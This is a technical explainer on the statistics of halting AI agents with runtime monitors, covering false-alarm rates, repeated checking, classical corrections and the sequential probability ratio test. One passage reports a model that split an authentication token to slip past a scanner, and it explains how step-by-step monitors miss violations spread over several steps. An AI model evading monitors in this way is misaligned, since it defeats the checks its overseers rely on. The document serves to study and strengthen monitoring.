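# Anytime-valid statistics for deciding when a runtime monitor should halt an AI agent

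## What a halting monitor decides and how its errors are counted

An AI agent, such as a language model that runs commands and edits files or a controller that moves a robot arm, works through a task by taking one action after another. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the agent while it works and can stop it. The monitor checks the agent after every step, so a threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on a single check can still be likely to cause one over a whole task. Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics for data that arrive piece by piece with no fixed sample size, deals with this problem. Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University developed it during the Second World War for industrial quality control. Its newer methods include "anytime-valid" ones, which keep their stated error rate no matter how often someone checks the data or when they stop.

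### The monitoring loop

A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring loop for language-model agents. The agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation, such as the output of a command. A second model, the verifier, reads everything so far and gives the run a score, typically between 0 and 1. The monitor combines the scores so far into one number and compares it with a threshold. If the number is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the operator's policy determines whether the run ends or waits for a reviewer. Otherwise, the agent takes its next step.

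Anthropic runs a version of this loop in its coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier judges potentially harmful actions before they execute, and a blocked agent usually looks for a safer route. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If no human is there to ask, the process terminates (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

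A monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss a violation spread over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that encountered a scanner for authentication tokens, split the token into two fragments and reassembled them at runtime. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run as it unfolds and can pause it. The user may then let the model continue if the alarm was false.

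### Healthy runs, failing runs and the moment of alarm

A statistical test rejects an assumption, called the null hypothesis, when the data would be too improbable if it were true. For a halting monitor, the null hypothesis is usually that the run is healthy, meaning that it would succeed, or stay within the rules, if left alone. The alternative hypothesis is that the run is failing. In Sadhuka and colleagues' formulation, runs that end in a correct answer produce score sequences with one probability distribution, runs that end in a wrong answer produce them with another, and an alarm amounts to rejecting the first distribution. If the two distributions are the same, no threshold on the scores can separate correct runs from wrong ones better than chance.

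Finishing without an alarm does not show that a run was healthy. The evidence against it may have stayed below the alarm threshold only because the verifier was weak or the run was short.

Calling a run "healthy" is also a claim about what would have happened without a halt, which no one can observe once the run is halted. Researchers therefore mostly count a monitor's errors on recorded runs that went to the end, applying the halting rule step by step as if each run were live.

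The step at which a monitor raises its alarm is a stopping time, meaning that the decision to stop at that step depends only on what has happened so far. The first step at which the score passes 5 is a stopping time, but the step at which the score peaks is not, because recognising a peak requires seeing later scores. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, defines the alarm time as the first step at which the score exceeds a threshold, or infinity if it never does.

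### The flag example

A small artificial example keeps the arithmetic simple, here and for the other methods. Suppose a checker flags each step independently, with probability 0.1 in a healthy run and 0.3 in a failing run.

A flag is then three times as probable if the run is failing. An unflagged step is 0.7/0.9 = 0.778 times as probable. Multiplying these factors over the steps gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the whole record is under failure than under health. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

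log-likelihood ratio = 1.099 × (flagged steps) − 0.251 × (unflagged steps)

where 1.099 is ln 3 and −0.251 is ln 0.778. One flag outweighs about four quiet steps. In a failing run the sum rises on average by 0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 = 0.154 per step. In a healthy run it changes by 0.1 × 1.099 − 0.9 × 0.251 = −0.116 per step.

After 20 steps, the sum averages +3.07 for failing runs, which corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of failure, and −2.33 for healthy runs, about 10 to 1 against. Individual runs vary widely around those averages. Four or more flags in 20 steps bring the sum above zero. This happens by chance in 13% of healthy runs, while 11% of failing runs have three or fewer flags and end below zero.

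Unlike in the example, designers of real monitors do not know the two probabilities in advance, and, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out, verifier scores generally depend on one another over time.

### Three ways to count false alarms

The false-alarm rate at one step is the probability that the alarm condition holds at a given step of a healthy run. The per-run false-alarm rate is the probability that a healthy run triggers an alarm at any step at all. The average run length, or ARL, is the expected number of healthy steps before the first false alarm, and to work it out one imagines a healthy run that never ends. (The "run" in this term is a stretch of steps without an alarm and has nothing to do with an attempt at a task.)

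People often quote one of these figures as though it settled the other two. Here are three halting rules on the flag example, with tasks that last 20 steps:

| Rule | False alarms at one step | Healthy runs halted | ARL | Failing runs halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first flag | 10% | 88% | 10 steps | 99.9% |
| Halt at two flags in a row | 1% | 16% | 110 steps | 77% |
| Halt at step 30, whatever happens | 0% up to step 20 | 0% | 30 steps | 0% |

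Waiting for two flags in a row gives a false alarm rate of only 1% per step, but it still halts about one healthy run in six. If the tasks last 100 steps, it halts 60% of healthy runs, even though its ARL and per-step rate are the same. The timer is useless as a monitor and has a much worse ARL than the two-flag rule, but its per-run false alarm rate is zero because all its false alarms come after the task is over.

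*RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, examines a corpus in which all 262 failures were runs that hit a limit of 220 steps. A monitor that did little more than measure elapsed time could appear to work well on that corpus.

Anthropic's figures show the same gap between per-step and per-run error rates at a realistic scale. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions. If each false block ended the session and false blocks were independent, the ARL would be 250 actions. A healthy session of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of being ended by a false block, and one of 500 actions an 87% chance. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting the agent retry. Under the limit of twenty blocks per session, false blocks alone would take 5,000 actions on average to stop the agent, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance.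 That last claim depends heavily on independence, which is doubtful because a classifier that misjudges an action may well misjudge the second attempt at it.

Developers seldom state which rate their deployment figures represent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block. This per-run figure counts both justified and mistaken blocks, so it is only an upper bound on the share of sessions with a false alarm. Per-step rates can also be ambiguous, because the denominator may be all actions or only those reviewed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's coding agent in which 10,000 actions led to 720 reviews and 7 denials. The denial rate is 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions, and only 3 of the 7 denials made the agent stop and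 ask the user.

For a monitor that ends runs, the per-run rate is the one to limit. Sadhuka and colleagues write the requirement as follows, with M_t for the monitor's number after step t, c for the threshold and α for the permitted error:

P(M_t > c at some step t, given a healthy run) ≤ α

The words "at some step" mean that the bound covers every check the monitor makes, however long the run lasts. Repeated checking, which statisticians call peeking, therefore cannot push the false-alarm rate above α. How small α should be depends on how common failures are and on the consequences of a halt.

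### Detection rate and detection delay

A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, so a limit on false alarms means little without a measure of how well the monitor detects failures. The detection rate, also called power or recall, is the share of failing runs in which the monitor raises an alarm before the run ends. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the failure and the alarm.

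A published average delay can make a monitor look faster than it is if it excludes the failing runs that the monitor missed. *Progress Probes $P^2$* makes the natural choice of averaging the alarm time over caught runs only. On the flag example, the two-flag rule needs 14.4 steps on average to halt a failing run that may go on indefinitely. With tasks of 20 steps, the average over caught runs is only 8.7, because it leaves out the 23% of failing runs that would take more than 20 steps to halt.

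The reported time to an alarm also depends on where counting starts. *Progress Probes $P^2$* counts from the beginning of the run, while Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, counts from the onset of the failure. If an agent goes wrong at step 38 and the alarm comes at step 40, the first convention gives an alarm time of 40 and the second gives a delay of 2.

Neither error rate follows from how well a monitor ranks runs, which is what many papers report first. The usual ranking measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dubey tested a monitor on agent runs from another project and got a respectable AUROC of 0.745. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor detected 4.8% of the failures, about the same share as halting 5% of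 runs at random would catch. In *RESCUE*, a learned failure detector ranked robot failures well, but a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms produced 26.5%, averaged over three training seeds. A simpler monitor, which measured how much repeated samples of the robot model's next action disagreed, produced 2.3%.

### Three questions a monitor may be answering

So far, we have treated each run as healthy or failing from its first step. *E-valuator* frames the problem this way, with each complete score sequence coming from either a healthy or a failing distribution. This is reasonable for an agent that misunderstood its instructions at the outset. All the evidence since step 1 then bears on whether the run is failing, so the monitor can add it up.

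Many agents begin well and then go wrong, for example by getting stuck in a loop or building on corrupted data from a tool. In Dubey's formulation, a run is either healthy or contains an onset at some unknown step, after which its behaviour shifts and the run ends in failure. Adding up evidence from the whole run then delays detection. Suppose the flag probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.3 after 100 healthy steps. The log-likelihood ratio is −11.6 on average when the jump occurs, and at 0.154 per step it needs about 76 failing steps to return to zero. A monitor for this problem has to prevent a long healthy period from outweighing recent signs of failure.

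A monitor may also have very little time to act. Among the 771 failures in the outside collection that Dubey used, 61% ended within three steps of onset, so an alarm four steps after onset would come too late for most of them. Only 6.9% left nine steps or more.

The remaining question is whether the agent's failure rate has risen across many runs. After a model update, an agent that used to fail on 5% of tasks may fail on 10%, but no single run need look unusual, since some runs failed before too. Each observation is now the score of one finished run or conversation. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this kind of monitoring as a shift from judging one answer to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" In the simplest version, the scores follow one distribution up to an unknown change time and another afterwards, and the designer trades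 false alarms against detection delay. A stream of finished runs has no natural end, so the ARL, counted in finished runs, is often the more useful limit on false alarms. An alarm comes too late to save any of the runs that produced it, so the responses Xie lists apply to the system: recalibration, an audit, human review, a fallback, or suspending the feature.

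## Why checking a confidence interval at every step inflates false alarms

A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value with a stated probability, usually 95%. A monitor can use one to decide when to halt an agent. For example, after each step it can compute a 95% interval for the agent's rate of flagged steps and halt the run if the whole interval lies above the rate of a healthy run.

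The trouble is that the 95% applies to a single step fixed in advance. If the operator decides beforehand to look only at step 30, the interval at step 30 misses the true value 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the intervals from step 1 to step 50 misses it is a different quantity, and usually a much larger one. Ham, Lindon and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, set the two guarantees side by side. With μ for the true value and I_t for the interval after step t, an ordinary interval gives

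P(μ is in I_t) ≥ 0.95, for each fixed t

while a monitor that checks at every step needs

P(μ is in I_t for every t) ≥ 0.95

The second guarantee implies the first, but not the other way round. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) traces the mismatch to the origins of classical tests in fields such as agriculture, where all the results of an experiment came in at once and nobody had a reason to analyze them more than once.

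### A fresh test at each step

Suppose first that the monitor runs a separate test on each step's new data, ignoring everything earlier, and that the tests are independent. If each test has a chance a of a false alarm, a healthy run gets past one check with probability 1 − a and past t checks with probability (1 − a)^t. So

P(false alarm by step t) = 1 − (1 − a)^t

With a = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after 10 steps, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. By step 14 the monitor has halted more than half of all healthy runs. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for watching deployed AI systems, gives the same formula for an operator who tests each new batch of production data separately.

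Independent false alarms at different steps inflate the overall rate, but the inflation is worst when no two false alarms fall on the same run. In that case, a 5% false alarm rate at each of 20 steps would halt every healthy run.

### An interval recomputed on accumulating data

More often the monitor keeps all its observations, so the interval at step 50 uses the 49 observations from step 49 plus one more, and the two checks nearly always agree. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives the correlation between the test statistics at two checks as the square root of the ratio of the smaller amount of data to the larger. The correlation is 0.99 between steps 49 and 50, and 0.32 between steps 5 and 50.

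Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much this kind of repeated testing raises the error rate. The third column below gives matching figures for normally distributed data with known variance, from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978). The last column comes from Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a blog post that repeated the 1969 calculation for yes/no data by simulating 10,000 sequences of fair coin tosses. Every test has a nominal error rate of 5%.

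| Checks | Fresh data each time | Accumulating, normal data | Accumulating, yes/no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 6% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 53% | |

Yes/no data produce fewer false alarms because counts are whole numbers. No result from the first five tosses of a coin is improbable enough to reject fairness at the 5% level, and at most later looks the closest achievable error rate is somewhat below 5%. The figures count intervals that miss the healthy value in either direction, so a monitor that halts only when the interval lies above that value makes about half as many false alarms in the early rows.

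The flag example from the previous section behaves much like the last column. Suppose the monitor halts a run at any step where a healthy run would have at most a 5% chance of producing at least as many flags by then. Checking only at step 20 would halt 4.3% of healthy runs, while checking at all 20 steps would halt 9.1%.

False alarms become even more likely with a higher nominal error rate or a longer sequence. Ham and colleagues simulated a t-test (the standard test of an average when the variance is unknown) with a nominal error rate of 10%, repeating it after every new observation. After 500 observations, the test had given a false alarm in about 70% of the simulations.

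The effect of continuous checking is harder to measure in real data, because nobody knows which effects are real. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) looked at 2,089 experiments in which Adobe's customers compared versions of a website or message. With continuous checking, an ordinary test gave a significant result in 901 of them. In 308 of those, about a third, the result was not significant under a method that allows for continuous checking. Some of the 308 are presumably real effects that the stricter method lacked the data to confirm, so a third is a rough upper limit on the share of the 901 that were false alarms caused by continuous checking.

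### Why the probability still tends to 1

The third column of the table climbs slowly but never levels off. Of the healthy runs, 81% get past 10 checks, 63% get past 100 and 47% get past 1,000. False alarms therefore end 22% of the remaining runs between checks 10 and 100, and 25% between checks 100 and 1,000. Each time the data grow tenfold, nine tenths of them are new, so the test statistic has a nearly fresh chance to stray far enough to cause a false alarm. The false alarm rate keeps climbing because the number of these chances is unlimited.

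The law of the iterated logarithm makes this exact. Take independent observations with mean 0 and variance 1, and let z_n be their sum divided by √n, which is the distance of the running average from its true value, counted in standard errors. A 95% interval excludes the truth whenever z_n is beyond ±1.96. According to the theorem, the peaks of z_n keep returning, with probability 1, to the neighbourhood of

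√(2 ln ln n)

That expression grows without bound, so z_n eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed number. An operator who checks for long enough will therefore halt every healthy run.

"Long enough" can be very long, however. The expression reaches 1.96 at around n = 1,000, but it does not reach 3 until n is about 10^39. For this reason I. J. Good, a statistician quoted by Science 2.0, called the objection "theoretical rather than practical". He estimated that to be reasonably sure of a three-standard-error result, someone would have to sample for billions of years. He is right about three standard errors, but a 95% interval uses about two, and at that threshold the table shows a third of healthy runs halted by step 50.

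That the false-alarm probability approaches 1 also depends on healthy runs having a true flag rate exactly equal to the tested value. If a healthy agent has 5% of its steps flagged and the monitor tests against 10%, the running average settles well below 10%. Later checks then add almost nothing to the total chance of a false alarm, which levels off below 1.

### When the inflation is small or absent

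Few checks do little harm. Two looks at accumulating data bring a nominal 5% to 8%, and three bring it to 11%.

Strong dependence between scores also limits the inflation. A verifier that rereads the whole run after each step may give nearly the same score every time, and if the score never changed after step 1, 50 checks would cause exactly as many false alarms as one. But a designer cannot assume such dependence. If all they know is that each of 50 checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the per-run rate could be anything from 5% to 100%.

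The inflation disappears if the designer sets the threshold using whole runs. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score drops below a fixed line. They set this line using past outputs with known labels, counting a safe output as a false alarm if its score drops below the line at any step. This count already covers every look, so checking at every step does not inflate the false alarm rate. In their tests on mathematical solutions and on attempts to provoke harmful answers, the monitor kept false alarms within the chosen limit. Sadhuka and colleagues also set their threshold on whole runs, using the highest value that the monitor's number reaches in each one. Unlike the confidence interval alone, both approaches need past runs that resemble future ones.

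### The classical corrections

Medical statisticians faced this problem decades before anyone monitored an AI agent. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had analysed the results of 33 while the trial was still running, most without a rule for when to stop.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. With a per-run limit of 5% and 50 steps, each check is allowed an error rate of 0.05/50 = 0.001, so the 95% interval is replaced by a 99.9% interval, which extends 3.29 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. If the tests are independent, the per-run false alarm rate is 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%, just under the limit. The correction also keeps the false alarm rate within the limit under any pattern of dependence, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate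 chances.

The price is slower detection. When an agent really has changed, the average of z grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it takes (3.29/1.96)² = 2.8 times as many steps to reach the new line. And on accumulating data much of that price buys nothing, since the checks overlap and the true error falls far below the limit. In the flag example, with 20 steps and a limit of 5%, Bonferroni allows 0.25% per check:

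| Rule | Healthy runs halted | Failing runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| One check, at step 20, at 5% | 4.3% | 76% |
| A check at every step, at 5% | 9.1% | 81% |
| A check at every step, at 0.25% | 0.6% | 43% |

The operator was willing to halt 5% of healthy runs by mistake, but the monitor halted only 0.6% of them and missed more than half the failures. Part of the gap between 5% and 0.6% again comes from counts being whole numbers. The single check at step 20 performs well by comparison, but it comes too late to halt the run.

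Group sequential designs are less strict than Bonferroni because they account for how the looks overlap. The designer fixes the number of looks in advance and sets the threshold so that the total error is exactly 5%. By Pocock's figures, ten looks can each use a level of 0.0106, where Bonferroni would allow 0.005. Twenty looks can each use 0.0075, three times the Bonferroni level. McPherson had found nearly the same level for ten looks, 0.0107, in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

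Pocock illustrated the rule with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. He supposed that five looks were planned, so each look required a significance level of 0.0158. The last look gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally effective) between 0.0158 and 0.05. Pocock considered this result interesting but inconclusive under the five-look rule, although it would have been enough to declare one treatment better in a single test at the 0.05 level.

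The stopping threshold need not be constant. O'Brien and Fleming proposed one that starts high and falls with each look. For five looks, the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors, the last of which is only slightly stricter than the threshold for a single test. Trial organisers like this design because early patients are often unrepresentative. There is less reason to use it for a halting monitor, because early halts prevent the most harm.

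Both designs assume looks at equal intervals, which real trials did not keep to. DeMets and Lan recount the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, whose safety board met on calendar dates rather than after equal numbers of deaths. The board stopped the trial at the sixth of seven planned looks, with a statistic of 2.82 against a line of 2.23, and critics later asked what the line would have meant if the board had called an extra meeting. Lan and DeMets addressed this problem with alpha spending. The designer fixes a curve for how much of the permitted error may be used by the time any given fraction of the data has arrived. Each look can use whatever the curve has released since the last one, so the number and timing of the looks can stay open. With a permitted error of 5%, a curve matched to Pocock's constant line releases 3.1 percentage points by the halfway point, while one matched to O'Brien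 and Fleming's falling line releases only 0.6.

Someone must know or estimate the total amount of data in advance, because otherwise "halfway" has no meaning. A clinical trial has a target number of patients, but an agent's run ends when the agent finishes, and nobody knows beforehand whether that will be at step 20 or step 200.

Suppose the operator plans for 50 steps and divides a 5% false-alarm budget evenly among them. A run that finishes at step 20 has used only 2%, so the monitor was less sensitive than it could have been. A run that reaches step 51 has no budget left, so the monitor must either stop raising alarms just when the run has become unusually long or exceed its false-alarm limit. Planning for a hard cap on steps keeps the budget from running out but leaves even more of it unused in short runs. Under a cap of 220 steps, like the one in the *RESCUE* robot data, a 20-step run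 would use less than a tenth of its budget.

The allowed false-alarm probability of 0.05 can also be divided among infinitely many checks. For example, the check at step t can receive 0.05/(t(t + 1)), which keeps the total within 0.05 however long the run lasts. But by step 50 the share is only about 1 in 51,000, so the interval must extend 4.3 standard errors to each side. As with Bonferroni, the intervals are wider than necessary unless the calculation accounts for the overlap between checks. The usual way to account for it assumes normally distributed statistics with independent increments, an assumption that verifier scores seldom meet.

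When the length is fixed in advance, few methods outperform the classical designs. In Maharaj and colleagues' simulations of comparisons between identical web pages, an alpha-spending design had a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% at the planned end. It also had the most power of the methods that kept false alarms within the limit. The anytime-valid method that Adobe adopted needed two to three times the sample of a single fixed test to reach the same power. Adobe chose it anyway because its customers look at their data whenever they want and often continue past the planned end.

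### Why a calibrated score does not help

A verifier's score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 90% of runs scored 0.9 succeed. Even with a calibrated score, halting any run whose score drops below 0.01 can stop more than 1% of the healthy runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues give a counterexample in which the monitor checks the score only once. A very poor agent makes 100,000 runs. The verifier scores 99,000 of them at 0.005, and 495 of those succeed. It scores the other 1,000 at 0.5, and 500 of those succeed. The score is perfectly calibrated, but halting every run that scores below 0.01 stops 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of about 50% where the operator expected 1%. Calibration concerns only how many runs with a given score succeed, so working out the false-alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that score low, also requires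 knowing how common success is.

Checking at every step adds a second problem, which affects good agents too. If 90% of runs in the flag example are healthy, then 75% of the runs flagged at any particular step are healthy, as are 92% of those not flagged. A verifier that gives 0.75 to a flagged step and 0.92 to an unflagged one is therefore calibrated at every step. But an operator who halts whenever the score falls below 0.8 is halting at the first flag, and that rule ended 88% of healthy runs in the previous section. This happens because the operator acts on the lowest of twenty scores, each calibrated only for its own step. With real agents, Sadhuka and colleagues found that recalibrating the verifier's scores did not keep false alarms within the limit.

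A stronger kind of calibration does survive repeated checking. Suppose the score equals the probability of success given everything in the run so far, so that it is still correct at the moment of the alarm. If the monitor halts only when the score is at or below τ, at most a fraction τ of the halted runs would have succeeded, and it follows that

P(halt, given a healthy run) ≤ τ × P(halt) / P(healthy run)

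For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, τ = 0.05 keeps the per-run false-alarm rate below 5.6% however often the monitor checks. For the poor agent in the counterexample, which succeeds in about 1% of runs, τ = 0.01 gives a bound of 99.5%, which is almost no protection. The bound weakens as the success rate falls, and the success rate can change from one set of tasks to the next. Dividing the odds of failure given the evidence by the odds of failure before the run began gives the likelihood ratio, which removes this dependence on the success rate.

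## The sequential probability ratio test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the oldest sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). After every observation, the SPRT compares the likelihood ratio with two boundaries. Reaching one boundary leads to the decision that the agent is failing, and reaching the other to the decision that it is healthy. Testing continues while the ratio is between them.

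### Two boundaries

The designer picks a false-alarm target a, the share of healthy runs it is acceptable to halt, and a miss target b, the share of failing runs it is acceptable to let through. After each step the monitor adds that step's log-likelihood ratio to a running sum and applies this rule:

- halt the run if the sum is at or above ln((1 − b)/a)
- accept the run as healthy, and stop watching it, if the sum is at or below ln(b/(1 − a))
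- otherwise let the agent take another step

In the flag example, a flag adds 1.099 to the sum and a quiet step subtracts 0.251. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. Three flags in a row at the start bring the sum to 3.30, which halts the run. Three flags with one quiet step among them bring it to 3.04, which also halts the run, but with two quiet steps the sum is only 2.79 and a fourth flag is needed. Nine quiet steps at the start bring the sum to −2.26, and the monitor accepts the run.

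A short argument in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains why the boundaries have this form. Take any record of flags and quiet steps that ends in a halt. Its likelihood ratio is at least (1 − b)/a, so the record is at least that many times more probable in a failing run than in a healthy one. Adding up all such records gives

P(halt, given a failing run) ≥ ((1 − b)/a) × P(halt, given a healthy run)

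If the test misses exactly a fraction b of failing runs, the left side is 1 − b, and the false-alarm rate can be at most a. The same argument with the hypotheses swapped gives the lower boundary. The argument doesn't depend on how often the monitor checks, so the error bounds still hold when it checks after every step.

### How many steps a decision takes

The expected length of the test comes from a result called Wald's identity. If the steps are independent and identically distributed, then for any stopping time with a finite average,

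expected sum at stopping = expected number of steps × average change per step

Wald's approximation treats the sum as landing exactly on a boundary. A failing run then finishes at 2.89 with probability 0.90 and at −2.25 with probability 0.10, and its sum rises by 0.154 per step on average, so

expected final sum ≈ 0.90 × 2.89 − 0.10 × 2.25 = 2.38

expected steps ≈ 2.38/0.154 = 15.5

For a healthy run, the expected final sum is 0.05 × 2.89 − 0.95 × 2.25 = −1.99, and dividing by −0.116 gives 17.1 steps. A fixed-length test needs 33 steps to meet the same two targets. The sequential test is shorter on average because it can stop early when the evidence is clear and continue only when a run is still in doubt.

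### The optimality theorem

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that if any other test, sequential or not, has false-alarm and miss rates no higher than those of a given SPRT, it needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call the result "unexpectedly strong", since one would expect that accepting slower decisions on healthy runs would allow faster decisions on failing runs.

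The theorem requires each hypothesis to be a single, fully specified distribution and the observations to be independent draws from one of the two. In the flag example, a run flagged on about 19% of its steps fits neither hypothesis. Its sum drifts neither up nor down, so it can stay between the boundaries for a long time.

*Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) measures this effect on normally distributed data with both error targets at 5%. The SPRT took about 24 observations on average under either hypothesis but 42 when the true mean was halfway between them, and one simulated sequence took 384. A variant called the 2-SPRT, tuned to about the same error rates, averaged 37 observations at the midpoint and could never take more than 79. Its average under each of the two hypotheses was higher than the SPRT's, at about 27, as the theorem implies.

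What the theorem minimises includes the number of steps needed to declare a healthy run healthy, but the operator of a halting monitor gains little from that declaration because the agent keeps working either way. Only the time to halt a failing run matters much, and a one-boundary version of the test is optimal for that.

### Overshoot and the one-boundary test

In practice the sum seldom lands exactly on a boundary. Three opening flags take it to 3.30 when 2.89 would do, and the excess is called overshoot. It makes the test stricter than the designer asked for, and slower. Exact calculation for the flag example gives:

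| | Target or Wald's approximation | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs halted | 5% | 3.3% |
| Failing runs accepted | 10% | 9.4% |
| Average steps, failing run | 15.5 | 18.4 |
| Average steps, healthy run | 17.1 | 18.5 |

Overshoot matters more when single observations carry a lot of evidence. In the simulations for language-model debates described below, where one round can be decisive, the test took 65–80% more rounds than Wald's formula predicted.

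Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries ensure only that the false-alarm and miss rates sum to no more than a + b, and that the false-alarm rate is at most a/(1 − b). The boundaries do not ensure a false-alarm rate of a and a miss rate of b separately, though overshoot usually hides this gap. The gap arises because the proof above assumed that the test misses exactly a fraction b of the failing runs. If it misses fewer, the left side of the inequality is larger than 1 − b and the limit on false alarms loosens.

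The extreme case is a monitor with no lower boundary. Only an alarm can then end monitoring of a failing run, so the miss rate would be zero if the run could go on indefinitely. The upper boundary alone guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most a/(1 − b), which is 5.6% in the flag example. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, give 6.25% for b = 0.20.

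Halting at ln(1/a) instead keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a. This follows from Ville's inequality, which bounds the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches a given level in a healthy run. For a = 0.05, the boundary rises from 2.89 to 3.00. A failing run covers the extra 0.11 in less than one step on average, so a designer who wants only one boundary has no good reason to keep Wald's.

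Fischer and Ramdas also show how to recover some of what overshoot wastes. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 15 and the monitor halts at 20. A flag would triple the ratio to 45, well past the threshold. Their "boosted" test raises the ratio only to 20 after a flag, which allows it to reduce the ratio less after a quiet step. In this example, a quiet step multiplies the ratio by 0.963 instead of 0.778. The boosted test never halts later than the original and keeps the same guarantee. However, calculating the correction requires the exact distribution of the next observation in a healthy run, which most monitor designers don't have.

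### What changes when the data come from a running agent

The first problem is the lower boundary, where the monitor accepts a run and stops checking it. This is safe only if the agent's condition cannot change. In the flag example, the monitor accepts 73% of healthy runs by step 20, so if an agent works properly for 20 steps and then starts to fail, there is a 73% chance that monitoring has already stopped.

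Early acceptance makes sense in online experiments. Ho and Thomas run a version of the SPRT at the software company Atlassian to decide whether a new feature improves on the old one. More than 75% of their decisions came from the lower boundary, and the median experiment used 45.5% less data than a fixed plan. Ending an unpromising experiment early lets the company assign its users to another one, whereas ending the monitoring of an agent early only saves running the verifier.

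Dropping the lower boundary costs almost nothing in detection. For tasks that last 20 steps, the flag example gives:

| Rule | Healthy runs halted | Failing runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's two boundaries | 2.3% | 63% |
| One boundary, at ln(1/0.05) | 2.1% | 62% |

Both do much better than the Bonferroni correction, which halted 43% of failing runs under the same 5% limit. Sadhuka and colleagues also use only an upper threshold and keep testing until the agent finishes. This does not fully solve the problem of late failures, which CUSUM is designed to address.

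The table also shows that a test can exceed its miss target when runs are limited in length. The designer set a target of 10% misses, but the two-boundary test fails to halt 37% of failing runs. It wrongly accepts 7%, and the other 30% reach step 20 with the sum still between the boundaries. Cutting the test short cannot add false alarms, but it turns every undecided failing run into a miss.

A harder problem is that the test needs both distributions, which designers seldom know. The healthy distribution is more important to get right, because the limit on false alarms depends only on it. If failing runs are flagged on 20% of their steps instead of the assumed 30%, the sum rises by only 0.019 per step, and a typical failing run would need more than 150 steps to reach the boundary. The monitor is then close to useless, but the limit on false alarms still holds. If healthy runs are flagged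 on 15% of their steps instead of the assumed 10%, the limit fails, and the bound for the one-boundary test rises from 5% to about 33% on runs of unlimited length. Estimating the ratio from past runs introduces further errors, so a designer cannot simply apply Wald's boundaries to the estimate.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of separate steps requires the observations to be independent. A verifier that rereads the whole transcript may flag the same mistake repeatedly, and the SPRT would count each flag as new evidence. If every observation appears twice in a row, the monitor squares the true likelihood ratio, so it halts when that ratio reaches √20, or about 4.5, instead of 20. The guaranteed limit on false alarms then rises from 5% to 22%. When observations are dependent, the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence remains valid if the designer can compute it.

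### Ending a debate between language models

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses the SPRT to decide when to end a debate between language models. In such a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Most systems fix the number of rounds in advance. Morandi had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate, and a second instance of Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, scored their agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. An SPRT with both error targets at 5% used these scores, and the debate ended when the test reached either boundary or after eight rounds.

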